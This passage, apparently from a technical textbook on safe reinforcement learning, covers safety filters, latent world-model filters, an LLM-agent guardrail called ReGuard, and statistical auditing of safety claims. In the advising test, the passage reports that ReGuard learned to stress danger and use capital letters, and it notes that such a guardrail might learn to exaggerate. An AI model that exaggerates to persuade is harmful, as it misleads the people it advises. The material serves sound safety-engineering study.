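When the robot was walking, FAITH kept 97 per cent of the unfiltered return. Its safety rate corresponds to 2 failures in 4,096 runs, compared with 12 for the barrier filter that earned almost the same return. The robot started at rest and could have stayed safe by standing still, so all these failures were avoidable.

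The result under pushes is less clear. FAITH's lead over the best barrier filter was 0.93 percentage points, or about 1.2 standard errors if the runs were independent, so it may be due to chance. FAITH's return was 31 per cent lower because the robot fell away from the protected region instead of keeping its balance. Zhang and colleagues define safety as protecting the person, so a fall does not count as a violation. An owner who also wants to protect the robot would need a different harm function.

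Nobody knows how many of the pushed robots were already certain to fail, so the failures may include both avoidable and unavoidable ones. In runs where every method failed, the deepest intrusion into the region averaged 0.153 with FAITH, 0.165 to 0.175 with the barrier filters and 0.253 with no filter, though the depth varied widely between runs. A physical robot recovered from a light push and fell away from a set of boxes after a stronger one, but Zhang and colleagues collected no failure statistics on hardware.

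### The cost of a wrong verdict

A false-safe error is most harmful at the edge of the feasible set. If the learned value for coasting at 6 m and 10 m/s is too low by 0.5, the filter accepts coasting and makes an avoidable collision certain. At 3 m the collision is already unavoidable, but the same kind of error can make the impact worse if the policy keeps pursuing its reward instead of braking.

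A false-doomed error makes the controller minimise harm when it could have continued its task. At 8 m the car would only stop earlier than necessary, which is a minor problem. The error is much more serious for a humanoid that throws itself to the ground after a push it could have withstood.

These consequences suggest using two thresholds. The controller should reject an action on moderate evidence that it leads to a doomed state, since another action is usually available. It should require stronger evidence before irreversibly abandoning the task. Between the two thresholds, it can follow a backup policy designed to keep the robot and the people around it safe.

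The methods also respond differently to uncertainty. Feasible policy iteration switches from one goal to the other at its threshold. RESPO shifts between them gradually, so an estimated failure probability of 0.5 halves the weight of the reward. FAITH's task policy does not weigh the two goals, so an error in the feasibility estimate affects it only through the actions that the filter changes.

### Choosing a method

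1. Define a harm function that ranks violations by severity, and decide whether training may cause any. Violations are usually acceptable in a simulator but often unacceptable on real equipment.
2. If an accurate model has no more than about six state variables, try to compute the feasible set. Build a filter from it and train any standard learner behind that filter. This comes closest to the conditions of the theorem and also keeps the system safe during training.
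3. If the model is too large for this but a backup policy can bring the system to a safe stop, simulate the backup policy after each proposed action. Training will be free of violations as long as the model is accurate and the runs start where the backup policy works. If the filter blocks too many useful actions, improve the backup policy.
4. If there is no model to run forward but violations are acceptable during training, learn the safety value from experience. A learned filter such as FAITH suits systems with many actuators and little time to compute each action. RESPO is a better choice if outcomes are random or the system can recover from violations. Feasible policy iteration produces a single policy that needs no filter in operation. State-dependent multipliers can do this too, but they need several training runs to check that the result is stable.
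5. If there is no model and violations are unacceptable, learn from existing records. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) pursues the two-part goal in this way, and *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) addresses records with few violations. If the records contain no failures or recoveries near the boundary, keep the existing controller in charge until there is independent evidence that the new policy is safe.

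## When the state is seen only through images or text

The methods described so far need measurements, such as the car's distance from the obstacle. A robot lifting an open bag of sweets has only camera images and the positions of its joints. Nobody can write a formula for how close the bag is to spilling, but a person can easily see whether sweets have spilled onto the table.

Images also leave out part of the state. Suppose the braking car has only a camera. One frame shows the distance but not the speed, and from 8 m the car can stop if it is moving at 10 m/s but not at 20 m/s. Two frames 0.1 s apart also show the speed, but if each distance can be wrong by 10 cm, the speed can be wrong by 2 m/s. A car that seems to be moving at 10 m/s may be moving at 12 m/s and need 7.8 m to stop instead of 5.5 m. A filter that has to keep the car safe in every state consistent with the images must therefore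 brake more than 2 m earlier.

### Learning a filter from recorded images

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, replace the missing measurements with learned components:

1. Train a *world model* on recorded images and actions. One network, the encoder, compresses each image into a list of numbers z, the *latent state*. Another predicts the next z from the current z and an action.
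2. Label the recorded images that show a failure, and train a classifier on z. Its output takes the place of h, so it is positive for failures and negative otherwise.
3. Learn the safety value of each z with the discounted recursion of Fisac and colleagues. The world model supplies the next states, so this step causes no new spills. Simulated runs start from recorded images and stay short, because prediction errors build up.
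4. In operation, predict the z that the proposed action leads to. If its safety value leaves enough margin, apply the action. Otherwise apply the learned backup policy.

The people who label the images only have to recognise failures that have already happened. In one simulated task, a robot had to pull a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In a recording of a failed attempt, the classifier detected the failure at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen. At step 14, when they began to tip, the safety value already showed that the failure was unavoidable.

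Nakamura and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and steers around an obstacle, a problem small enough to solve on a grid. The filter wrongly classified 0.3 per cent of all states as safe and 2.1 per cent as doomed. A learner that received the car's true position had error rates of 1.1 and 0.8 per cent. From 250 feasible starts, the image-based backup policy kept the car safe in 240 cases and the other learner's policy in 246. Using images therefore reduced performance only slightly here, but the recordings covered the car's possible movements well. When they contained no right turns, the filter classified states as doomed if only a right turn could save the car.

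In the block task, the filter reduced the number of runs with a toppled block from 18 to 10 out of 50, and the robot completed the task in the other 40. A filter based on the estimated risk of a violation was very sensitive to its threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 reduced violations from 14 to 11, but the robot left 35 runs unfinished at the lower setting.

A real robot arm had to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The training data contained 1,300 recordings, including 150 deliberate spills. A policy that lifted the bag by its closed end spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it. Three of those four spills were a single sweet each, and the other was about a quarter of the bag. A well-trained policy lost one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter.

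This filter switches abruptly to the backup policy at the last moment. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) instead uses the learned value as a barrier function, so the filter can correct actions smoothly. *AnySafe* (2025) lets an operator change what counts as a failure while the system is running by supplying an image of the situation to avoid.

### When the world model predicts a safe future that will not happen

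The Skittles filter also worked on bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two of the three kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised the bags as similar but the world model could not predict how they would move.

In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on recordings in which a car never entered a certain dangerous region. When they simulated the car driving into that region, the model predicted that the car would suddenly appear somewhere safe. Errors like this are especially harmful to a safety value because the recursion uses the safest predicted action, so one false prediction of safety can make a doomed state seem escapable.

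Their remedy is to train several extra networks to predict the next latent state. The networks tend to agree where they have data and disagree where they don't. Let u measure the disagreement that remains after allowing for random noise. The constraint function then becomes

max{ h(z), κ(u − ε) },

where ε is a threshold and κ a positive scaling constant. A prediction with u above ε now counts as a failure. The recursion therefore also treats a state as doomed if the robot cannot avoid reaching unfamiliar territory from it, which lets the filter act before the robot gets there.

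Seo and colleagues choose the threshold ε by *conformal calibration*, which uses scores from held-out recordings to set a value that new cases of the same kind will exceed only with a chosen small probability. This limits false alarms in familiar situations but does not guarantee that the filter will detect unfamiliar ones, since there are no recordings of those. In a test with a simulated car, the filter recognised 95 per cent of unsafe states with the calibrated threshold, but only 43 per cent when the threshold was 0.3 higher.

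They also tested the filter on a simulated robot that had to remove the middle block from a stack of three, with 1,000 starts for each method:

| Filter | Success (%) | Failure (%) | Unfinished (%) | Steps overridden (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| Latent filter without uncertainty | 68 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| With disagreement, noise removed | 72 | 20 | 8 | 38 |
| With disagreement, noise included | 54 | 18 | 28 | 51 |

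The version that included noise had slightly fewer failures, but it left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished because it counted ordinary randomness as lack of knowledge. Even the best version failed in a fifth of the runs. One reason may be that networks trained on the same data can make the same wrong prediction, which keeps u low. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a familiar situation does not guarantee a correct prediction.

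### Hazards that the observation does not show

More training data does not help if the sensors miss the hazard altogether. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) demonstrates this with two tasks on a real robot arm.

In one task, the robot holds a pan of wax on a hotplate and must lift it before the wax gets hotter than 72°C. A filter trained on colour images failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials, while one that also had an infrared camera lifted it every time. In the other task, the robot tilts an opaque bottle that may be empty or full of rice. Colour images show a spill only once it has happened. The world model trained on them gave a spill a probability below 0.2 for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also received data from a touch sensor did so for only one such movement.

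To find such gaps in advance, Kim and colleagues measure how much of the uncertainty about the safety label an image removes. For the wax, colour images removed about 22 per cent and infrared images 80 per cent. Ordinary accuracy hides this difference, mainly because most frames were safe. A classifier using colour images was right 87 per cent of the time, but its average accuracy over the two classes was only 63 per cent. For the rice, colour images removed 96 per cent of the uncertainty, because they show a spill that has already happened. The difficulty there is predicting the spill, so engineers have to compare forecasts several steps ahead with what happened.

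The remedies made the robot safer but more cautious. For the wax, the team trained a world model to reconstruct infrared images from colour ones. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though often earlier than necessary. It had learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but it still could not infer the wax's temperature.

In the rice task, each filter was calibrated to accept about 12 per cent of the movements that cause a spill. With a full bottle, each filter allowed a spill in 7 of 50 runs. With an empty bottle, the filter with touch data let the robot pour in 30 of 50 runs, while the filter without it did so in only 9. Calibration can reduce dangerous errors by refusing more safe actions, but it cannot supply information the filter lacks.

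#### Losing a visible obstacle

The encoder can also discard a hazard that the image shows clearly. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, trained a world model on a simulated ball in a maze with a block in a random position. The model learned to predict its own next latent state, which it could do without tracking the block. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and caused a collision in the other. A filter using this latent state made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, so it was always wrong about one of them.

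To compare encoders, Mootz and colleagues group recorded transitions with similar latent states and actions into cells. The *overlap* is the share of safe transitions that are in a cell with at least one unsafe transition. If a filter treats everything in a cell alike and rejects every recorded unsafe transition, it also rejects at least this share of the safe ones. For example, if a cell contains nine safe transitions and one unsafe one, the filter must reject all ten. A trained classifier can make finer distinctions within a cell, so the overlap does not predict its refusal rate.

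They compared three ways of using the safety labels, with each filter calibrated to accept about 2 per cent of unsafe actions:

| Use of the safety labels | Overlap | Safe actions refused (%) | Unsafe actions accepted when the block is the hazard (%) | Goals reached (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on an unchanged world model | 0.96–0.97 | 30.2 | 15.3 | 39 |
| Added to the world model's training | 0.94–0.96 | 31.8 | 11.6 | 32 |
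| Separate encoder trained only on safety | 0.44–0.46 | 16.1 | 2.9 | 72 |

All three filters came close to the 2 per cent target overall, but the first accepted 15.3 per cent of the actions that were unsafe because of the block. This did not show in the overall rate because the walls caused most of the unsafe actions. With no filter, the planner also reached 72 per cent of its goals, but 48 per cent of runs ended in a collision, compared with 7 per cent with the separate encoder.

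The experiment covers one maze and one world model, and the first two designs had only one training run each. The calibration applies to random actions like those in the recordings, but a planner may propose dangerous actions of a different kind.

### A guardrail that judges consequences

A *language-model agent* uses a large language model, a network trained to generate text, to take actions such as clicking a button or placing an order. A *guardrail* is a component that checks the agent's outputs. Most guardrails classify an output by its text or its immediate result, and block it if it seems harmful. They are myopic filters because they don't consider later consequences, and they can only replace a blocked output with a refusal.

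Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, instead treat the agent as a system to control:

- The *state* is the situation in the world, such as the contents of a shopping cart and the time left before checkout. The agent sees only a text description, so the guardrail works with a language model's internal representation of that text.
- An *action* is a piece of text that a program or a person turns into a change in the world.
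- A *failure* is an outcome, such as a collision or an overspent budget. The constraint value measures how far away that outcome is.

One of their tasks shows why an action's consequences matter. An agent must get a cart below $50 before checkout and can remove at most five items. Suppose the cart contains five items at $20 and five at $9, for a total of $145. Removing the five $20 items leaves $45. If the agent removes a $9 item first, the lowest total it can reach is $56, so it is certain to exceed the budget. Yet the text "remove the $9 item" looks harmless, and the action lowers the total.

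#### How the guardrail works

Pandya and colleagues' guardrail, ReGuard, is a small language model with a billion parameters. A language model normally scores each possible next *token*, a word or part of a word. Pandya and colleagues retrain the model so that each score estimates the safety value of choosing that token. The best score indicates whether the agent can still avoid failure, and the token with that score provides a correction.

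The world changes only when the text is complete, so the discount applies once per action, not once per token. Otherwise a longer sentence would make a later failure count for less. The search considers only tokens to which the original model assigns high probability, which keeps the text readable but could exclude the only safe action if it is unusual. The same guardrail can check different agents without access to their parameters.

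#### Driving from a text description

In the main test, the controller reads a description of a vehicle's position and chooses whether to steer left, steer right or go straight. The vehicle moves at constant speed and cannot stop. These are the results when each method makes every decision itself:

| Method | Reached the goal safely (%) | Failed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learner with the true state | 85.2 | 13.2 |
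| ReGuard | 77.3 | 18.8 |
| Trained on a language model's safety ratings of actions | 44.4 | 55.6 |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o | 31.7 | 68.2 |

ReGuard trained for 66 hours in this environment, while the GPT models had only instructions. The comparison therefore supports training on outcomes but is weak evidence of what a general model could achieve with training or more time to reason.

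ReGuard's monitor was less reliable than its driving. It rejected only 56 per cent of the actions after which its own recovery policy failed, which means that many of its errors were false-safe (unsafe actions judged safe). It seldom rejected an action from which the best policy could have recovered. Pandya and colleagues conclude that the monitor overestimates how well its recovery policy can perform.

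They also tested whether an ordinary guardrail would work if it had a good recovery policy. They trained a version of Llama Guard, an existing guardrail, to predict whether the next action would cause an immediate failure. By itself, the guardrail stopped the simulation before most collisions, but the vehicle reached its goal no more often than without it. They then combined it with a recovery policy that had reached the goal in 81.9 per cent of runs when the policy made every decision. This barely helped, because the guardrail often raised the alarm too late for the vehicle to recover.

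#### Shopping and giving advice

In the shopping task, ReGuard met the budget from 7 of 8 starting carts. GPT-4o did equally well without special training, and three smaller Llama models succeeded from 4 or 5. Eight carts are too few to rank the methods reliably.

In another test, ReGuard advised a simulated driver, played by a second language model, and intervened only when the driver's intended action seemed unsafe. ReGuard's instructions included the correct steering action, so the test measured how well it could persuade the driver, not whether it could find a safe action. The failure rate fell from 54.7 to 25.4 per cent. With a driver who listened only to urgent advice, the rate fell from 67.8 to 57.1 per cent, and ReGuard learned to stress the danger and use capital letters. Its training objective measured safety but not honesty, so a similar guardrail might learn to exaggerate.

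### When refusing makes things worse

Refusing to act is a safe backup only if the agent can stop in its current state without causing harm. In the driving task, the vehicle keeps moving if the guardrail blocks every command. If checkout is automatic and the agent refuses to change the $145 cart, the user pays $145.

Suppose an agent has to move a traveller to a later flight. It cancels the old booking, and the guardrail then blocks the new one because it costs too much. Both decisions may seem reasonable, but the traveller now has no flight. The guardrail should have checked the price before it allowed the cancellation. A safer plan is to book the new flight first, if the agent can cancel that new booking for free, and then cancel the old one. The agent can then stop after any step and leave the traveller with a flight, much as a terminal set lets the car stop safely at the end of every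 plan.

Some actions have no backup. An agent that sends a password to a stranger cannot take the message back, although changing the password may limit the harm. The guardrail has to reject such an action before the agent takes it.

The comparison with physical control is weaker in other respects. A shopping page may not show that the user's rent is due tomorrow, and the guardrail then has the same problem as the robot with the opaque bottle. Pandya and colleagues work with a single estimate of the state, but note that a stricter version would require safety in every state consistent with the text. Money and distance also provide a natural measure of how close a failure is, but a breach of privacy often has no such measure. A yes-or-no label can replace the measure, but it gives the learner less warning of an approaching failure.

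Training also requires a simulator that reliably predicts the outcome of each action. Pandya and colleagues name this as a limitation, because many of the tasks people give agents have no such simulator. Their method has no formal guarantee of safety, and each guardrail enforces only the constraint it was trained on.

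## Testing the claim that a system stays out of doomed states

Learned filters and guardrails usually come without a proof of safety, and even a proof covers only a model of the machine. Anyone approving such a system therefore needs to test it. The audit below starts with the wording of the claim, because the wording determines which tests could refute it.

### Writing down the claim

A testable claim about the braking car specifies the starting states, the dynamics, the disturbances and the duration. For example, assume that the obstacle stands still, full braking removes 1 m/s per step and there are no disturbances. The claim is then that, from any speed up to 30 m/s and any distance of at least the stepwise stopping distance, the filter keeps the distance nonnegative forever, whatever the controller proposes. "The car does not hit obstacles" is too vague to test because it leaves out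 these conditions.

It also specifies the policy, because "a safe action exists from here" and "this controller will take it" need different tests.

The auditor then asks whether the claimed safe set is a proven inner approximation or only an estimate. If it is proven, a single doomed state inside it shows that the proof or one of its assumptions is wrong. If it comes from an unverified trained network, some errors are likely, and the auditor needs to find out how many. In an overview of method families, Schoellig and colleagues list the intrinsic guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning as "none", so any guarantee has to come from something added to it.

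The claim should also name the exact combination of components. Zhang and colleagues replaced FAITH's filter network with a search over 1,025 sampled actions and kept the same policy and safety value. In the task where a robot drives around a circle, the share of safe runs fell from 100 to 96.88 per cent.

### Searching for counterexamples

The auditor can test directly whether the claimed set is controlled invariant:

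1. Pick a state just inside the boundary of the claimed set.
2. Search for an action that keeps the next state in the set under every disturbance the claim covers.
3. If there is none, record the state as a counterexample.

Suppose a supplier claims that the car can be kept safe whenever d ≥ v²/20. At 10 m/s, the boundary is at 5 m. One step of full braking takes the car to 4 m at 9 m/s, but the formula requires 4.05 m at that speed. No other action leaves a smaller shortfall, so one simulated step refutes the claim. The same 5 cm shortfall appears on the boundary at every speed from 1 m/s upwards.

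A counterexample shows that the set is not controlled invariant, but the state may still be feasible, and simulating a backup policy can show that it is. Either way, a filter that relies on the set can run out of actions. With many actuators, a random search may miss a safe action, so failing to find one should count as a counterexample only if the search was exhaustive or a solver proved that none exists.

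#### Why ordinary runs miss these states

In the supplier's set, the states that fail the one-step test form a strip 5 cm wide. At 10 m/s on a 100 m road, about 1 in 1,900 randomly chosen distances in the set falls in that strip. States further inside pass the test even if they are doomed. From 5.2 m, for example, a car under full braking stays in the claimed set for four steps and leaves at the fifth.

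Typical trajectories are even less likely to reach the strip, because a good controller stays away from the boundary. Any that do reach it test only the part they visit. Zhang and colleagues report that FAITH's learned boundary is close to the exact one along the visited states, but this is little evidence about the rest of the boundary, where a new task policy or an unexpected push could take the system.

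An adversarial search looks for the worst state instead of waiting for one to turn up. For each state, an inner search finds the action that leaves the largest margin at the next step. An outer search then changes the state to make that margin as small as possible. For the supplier's set, the margin is

d − 0.1v − (v − 1)²/20

at speeds of 1 m/s or more. It shrinks by a metre for every metre the car moves closer, so a search that starts at 50 m heads straight for the boundary and finds the margin of −0.05 m. In more complicated systems the search can get stuck, so it should start from many different states.

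Developers can add the counterexamples to the training data and retrain. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) note in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* that many training methods for neural barrier functions use this loop. Each new version needs a new search, since fixing one part of the boundary can move another. An unsuccessful search doesn't prove that no counterexample exists. It also can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because the states it tries are not a random sample.

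### Counting the two errors separately

Suppose a test contains 1,000 states, 100 of them doomed. One monitor labels every state feasible. Another labels all 100 doomed states correctly but also labels 100 of the 900 feasible states doomed. Both are 90 per cent accurate. The first is useless because it makes a false-safe error in every doomed state. The second makes no false-safe errors and has a false-doomed rate of 11 per cent.

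The share of runs without a violation is just as hard to interpret, because it depends on how many starts were doomed. With 350 doomed starts among 4,096, as in FAITH's test with a point on a line, a perfect controller scores 91.5 per cent, and a worse one that also fails from 100 feasible starts scores 89.0 per cent. If half as many of the 4,096 starts were doomed, the worse controller would score about 93 per cent, which is higher than the perfect controller's score on the original test.

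False-doomed errors do not reduce the safety rate, but they can make a system perform worse at its task. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* compares two versions of a filter for a simulated quadrotor that had to fly a loop under a ceiling, one with a hand-designed backup policy and one with a learned one. Both were safe in all 10,000 test runs. The hand-designed policy could recover from 60 per cent of the states relevant to the task, and the learned policy from 84 per cent. The typical position error was 1.34 m with the hand-designed policy, which had the smaller safe set, and 0.59 m with the learned one.

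To estimate the two error rates, the auditor can simulate the best available backup policy from a random sample of states. Among states the system calls feasible, the policy will fail from every doomed one but may also fail from some feasible ones, so counting failures may overstate the false-safe rate. Among states the system calls doomed, each success proves a false-doomed error, but the policy may also fail from states that are feasible, so counting successes may understate the false-doomed rate. The auditor can make an exact comparison by reducing the problem to a few variables. For a vehicle with three state variables, the learned set in the same paper covered 98.18 per cent of the largest controlled invariant set on the cross-section tested, which gives a false-doomed rate of about 1.8 per cent there.

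### What a clean record shows

If each run fails with probability p, then n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability is 5 per cent when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n. After n runs without a failure, 3/n is therefore a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate.

FAITH had no violations from the 3,746 feasible starts, which bounds its failure rate at about 0.08 per cent. Zhang and colleagues used a separate set of runs to choose which version of each policy to test, so the choice does not bias this result. The bound would not hold if developers tested 20 policies and reported only one that had no violations. Even if each policy were bad enough to have only a 5 per cent chance of passing, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one passed.

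The bound applies only to starts drawn in the same way as in the test. If each kind of start is at most ten times as common in operation as in the test, the bound rises tenfold to 0.8 per cent. If operation includes starts that the test could not have drawn, there is no bound. Even at a failure rate of 0.08 per cent per run, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 runs is 55 per cent. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure.

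The steps of one trajectory are not independent, so a thousand of them do not count as a thousand tests. Similarly, repeated tests of one policy are not independent tests of the method that trained it. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* trained ten lane-keeping policies with a high penalty for violations but no safety guarantee, and each was safe in 1,000 test runs. These 10,000 runs bound the average failure rate of the ten policies at 0.03 per cent. But they amount to only ten trials of the training method, so up to 26 per cent of new training runs could produce a policy that fails such a test. The same method did have some violations on the quadrotor.

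### Correcting a learned set with simulations

The rule of three covers only a clean record. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, give a bound that allows for failures. They draw N random states from the learned safe set, simulate the learned safety policy from each, and count the k failures. With confidence 1 − β, the unsafe share of the set is at most ε if

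Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β.

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the true share were ε. For β = 0.05, the bound is about 3/N with no failures, 4.7/N with one and 6.3/N with two. FAITH's two failures in 4,096 walking runs therefore give an upper bound of 0.15 per cent.

If the bound is too high, the developer can shrink the set by keeping only states whose safety value meets a stricter threshold. Lin and Bansal did this for three simulated vehicles that had to avoid each other, a problem with nine state variables. An earlier method required the set to contain no sampled failures, so a few bad predictions could exclude a large region. Accepting some failures lowered the certified safety level from 99.999 to 99.974 per cent but made the set 45 per cent larger. They used a β of 10⁻¹⁶, which requires about 12 times as many failure-free samples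 as a β of 0.05. With such a small β, trying even a thousand thresholds on the same data barely weakens the conclusion.

Lin and Bansal derive this bound from *scenario optimisation*, which replaces a requirement on almost all cases with requirements on a random sample. They prove that conformal prediction in its usual form reduces to the same method. The two can still seem to give different results, because a conformal guarantee is often an average over all the test sets that could have been drawn. For 3,746 clean runs, the average failure rate is at most 1/3,747, or 0.027 per cent, a third of the 95 per cent confidence bound. An auditor should ask which of the two numbers a supplier is quoting.

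The simulations can also improve the network. Lin and Bansal retrained it to predict the simulated outcomes and gave optimistic errors a thousand times the weight of cautious ones. At a safety level of 99.99 per cent, the certified set grew by 2.3 per cent for the vehicles and 9.6 per cent for a rocket landing with six state variables. When they added no-go zones to the landing, only the retrained network had a set that could be certified at that level.

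The guarantee assumes that the simulator is correct and covers a fixed period. Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work. The guarantee also applies to runs that start at random states in the set and follow the learned safety policy, not to runs in which a filter uses the set. In the supplier's set for the car, only about 0.5 per cent of the distances at 10 m/s on a 100 m road are doomed. But if the controller never proposes braking, a minimal-change filter using this set lets the car coast to the set's edge on every approach, and every run ends in a collision. Runs with the filter therefore need testing too, preferably with a controller that keeps pushing towards the boundary.

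### Proving the condition for every state

Formal verification removes the dependence on a sample. Vertovec and colleagues verify neural control barrier functions in continuous time. For a network b that should be nonnegative exactly on the claimed set, they must prove two things:

- b is negative in every state outside the allowed set.
- Wherever b is nonnegative, some action within the actuator limits keeps its rate of change at −αb or above, where α is a positive constant.

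Earlier methods often gave the exact formulas to a solver that searched for a counterexample, but this search became too slow for large networks. Vertovec and colleagues instead divide the state space into small cells. In each cell, they compute linear upper and lower bounds on the network's output, its gradient and the dynamics, and combine them into bounds on the two conditions. If the worst value allowed by the bounds satisfies the conditions, they hold for every state in the cell. If not, the method splits the cell and repeats the check.

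Splitting helps, for example, in proving that x(1 − x) is below 0.3 for x between 0 and 1. The true maximum is 0.25, but multiplying the largest possible values of the two factors gives a bound of 1. Dividing the interval into eight equal cells lowers this bound to 0.3125, and halving the two middle cells lowers it to about 0.281, which completes the proof. Linear bounds are tighter than these constant ones, but the number of cells can still grow quickly. Sixteen cells per variable would mean about 17 million in six dimensions, so it helps to split only the undecided cells and to process many at once.

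The method verified larger networks than the exact solvers could. It also handles many kinds of network, whereas earlier methods based on splitting required a particular piecewise-linear design. A failed verification does not show that the set is unsafe, since the bounds may be too loose.

A proof in continuous time may not hold for a controller that acts in steps. The supplier's set meets both conditions in continuous time, but it fails the one-step test when the car is controlled in steps.

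### What "provably safe" covers

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* proves that its filter keeps a system safe whatever the task policy proposes, without verifying a large network. At every step, the filter simulates a learned backup policy and corrects the proposed action so that the backup can still bring the system to a small certified base set in time. The backup policy needs no separate proof because the simulation shows where it works.

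The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The designers know the dynamics exactly, and no disturbances act on the system.
- The base set is controlled invariant. The paper proves that a small enough set of this kind exists around a resting point that a linear controller can stabilise.
- Every run starts in a state from which the backup policy reaches the base set in time.
- The filter enforces its conditions exactly along the whole simulated path. In practice, it checks a finite number of points and solves each problem to a small tolerance.
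- The controller acts often enough that its checks also cover the time between them.

In simulation, the filter had no violations in 10,000 runs on each of two tasks, one with three state variables and the other with ten. When the researchers removed the filter from a trained quadrotor policy, no run was safe, so the safety came from the filter and not from what the policy had learned.

The last assumption is easy to overlook. The paper also tested model predictive shielding, which it classes as provably safe, with a controller acting 20 times a second. In the lane-keeping task, only 97.8 per cent of its runs were safe, and the worst one left the permitted lane by 67 cm. The new method has not been tested on hardware, and the paper defers uncertain dynamics and perception-based constraints to future work. It suggests that a differentiable simulator could replace the equations of motion, but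 the filter's conditions would then be approximate and need extra margins.

### How model error and delay invalidate a certificate

If the brakes are 5 per cent weaker than the model assumes, a car travelling at 10 m/s needs 5.78 m to stop. This is longer than the model predicts, so a car on the certified boundary hits the obstacle. Even with full-strength brakes, a delay of one step adds a metre to the stopping distance. A million simulations would reveal neither fault if the simulator used the same wrong model.

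The analysis behind the certificate has to include model error, which Schoellig and colleagues treat either as a disturbance with a known limit or as a probability distribution. If engineers estimate that limit from data, it is a statistical claim and needs its own test. Engineers can account for a delay by making commands that have not yet taken effect part of the state.

During operation, the system can compare each measured state with the one it predicted a step earlier. An error above the assumed limit means the certificate no longer applies, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. However, this check can miss faults that cause errors only during certain actions. Weak brakes cause a speed error of 0.05 m/s per step under full braking and none while the car coasts, so the fault could go undetected for months in a car that rarely brakes hard. A short brake test at a safe distance would find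 it.

The age of the sensor data also matters. On the physical humanoid, FAITH issued commands 50 times a second, but its laser scanner updated only 10 times a second, so the filter used each scan for five steps. A person walking at 1.5 m/s moves 15 cm between scans. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how sensor noise or delays affected safety on the robot.

### Signals to watch in operation

These signals can appear before any violation:

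| Signal | Likely causes | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Slack above the solver's tolerance | Penalty too low, conflicting constraints, or a state outside the safe set | Solve the step again with no slack allowed |
| No action passes the test | Doomed state, test too strict, conflicting constraints, or a solver error | Simulate the backup policy from that state |
| More frequent or larger interventions | Changed policy, new operating conditions, or a filter that acts too late | Replay the same situations with the previous policy |
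| Standing still although the controller proposes movement | Deadlock or false-doomed errors | Look for a safe route with a longer plan |
| Margins smaller than predicted | Model error, delay, or disturbances above the assumed limit | Compare predicted and measured states |

The logs should distinguish a state where no action passes the safety test from one where an action passes but the controller chose another. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a barely trained braking policy fails its safety test at the second step, but the next state still satisfies the real constraint and the violation comes only later. Investigators who started from the collision would look at the wrong moment, so the logs should also record the first failed test.

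A rise in the filter's interventions may mean either that the policy has become worse or that the system now works closer to obstacles, and a fall may mean only that the filter has stopped detecting danger.

Margins are useful because they change before the failure count does. Suppose a delivery car stops in front of the same obstacle every day, and its smallest distance from the obstacle shrinks from 1 m to 60 cm to 20 cm over three months. The car still hasn't hit anything, but the trend suggests that its brakes are wearing out.
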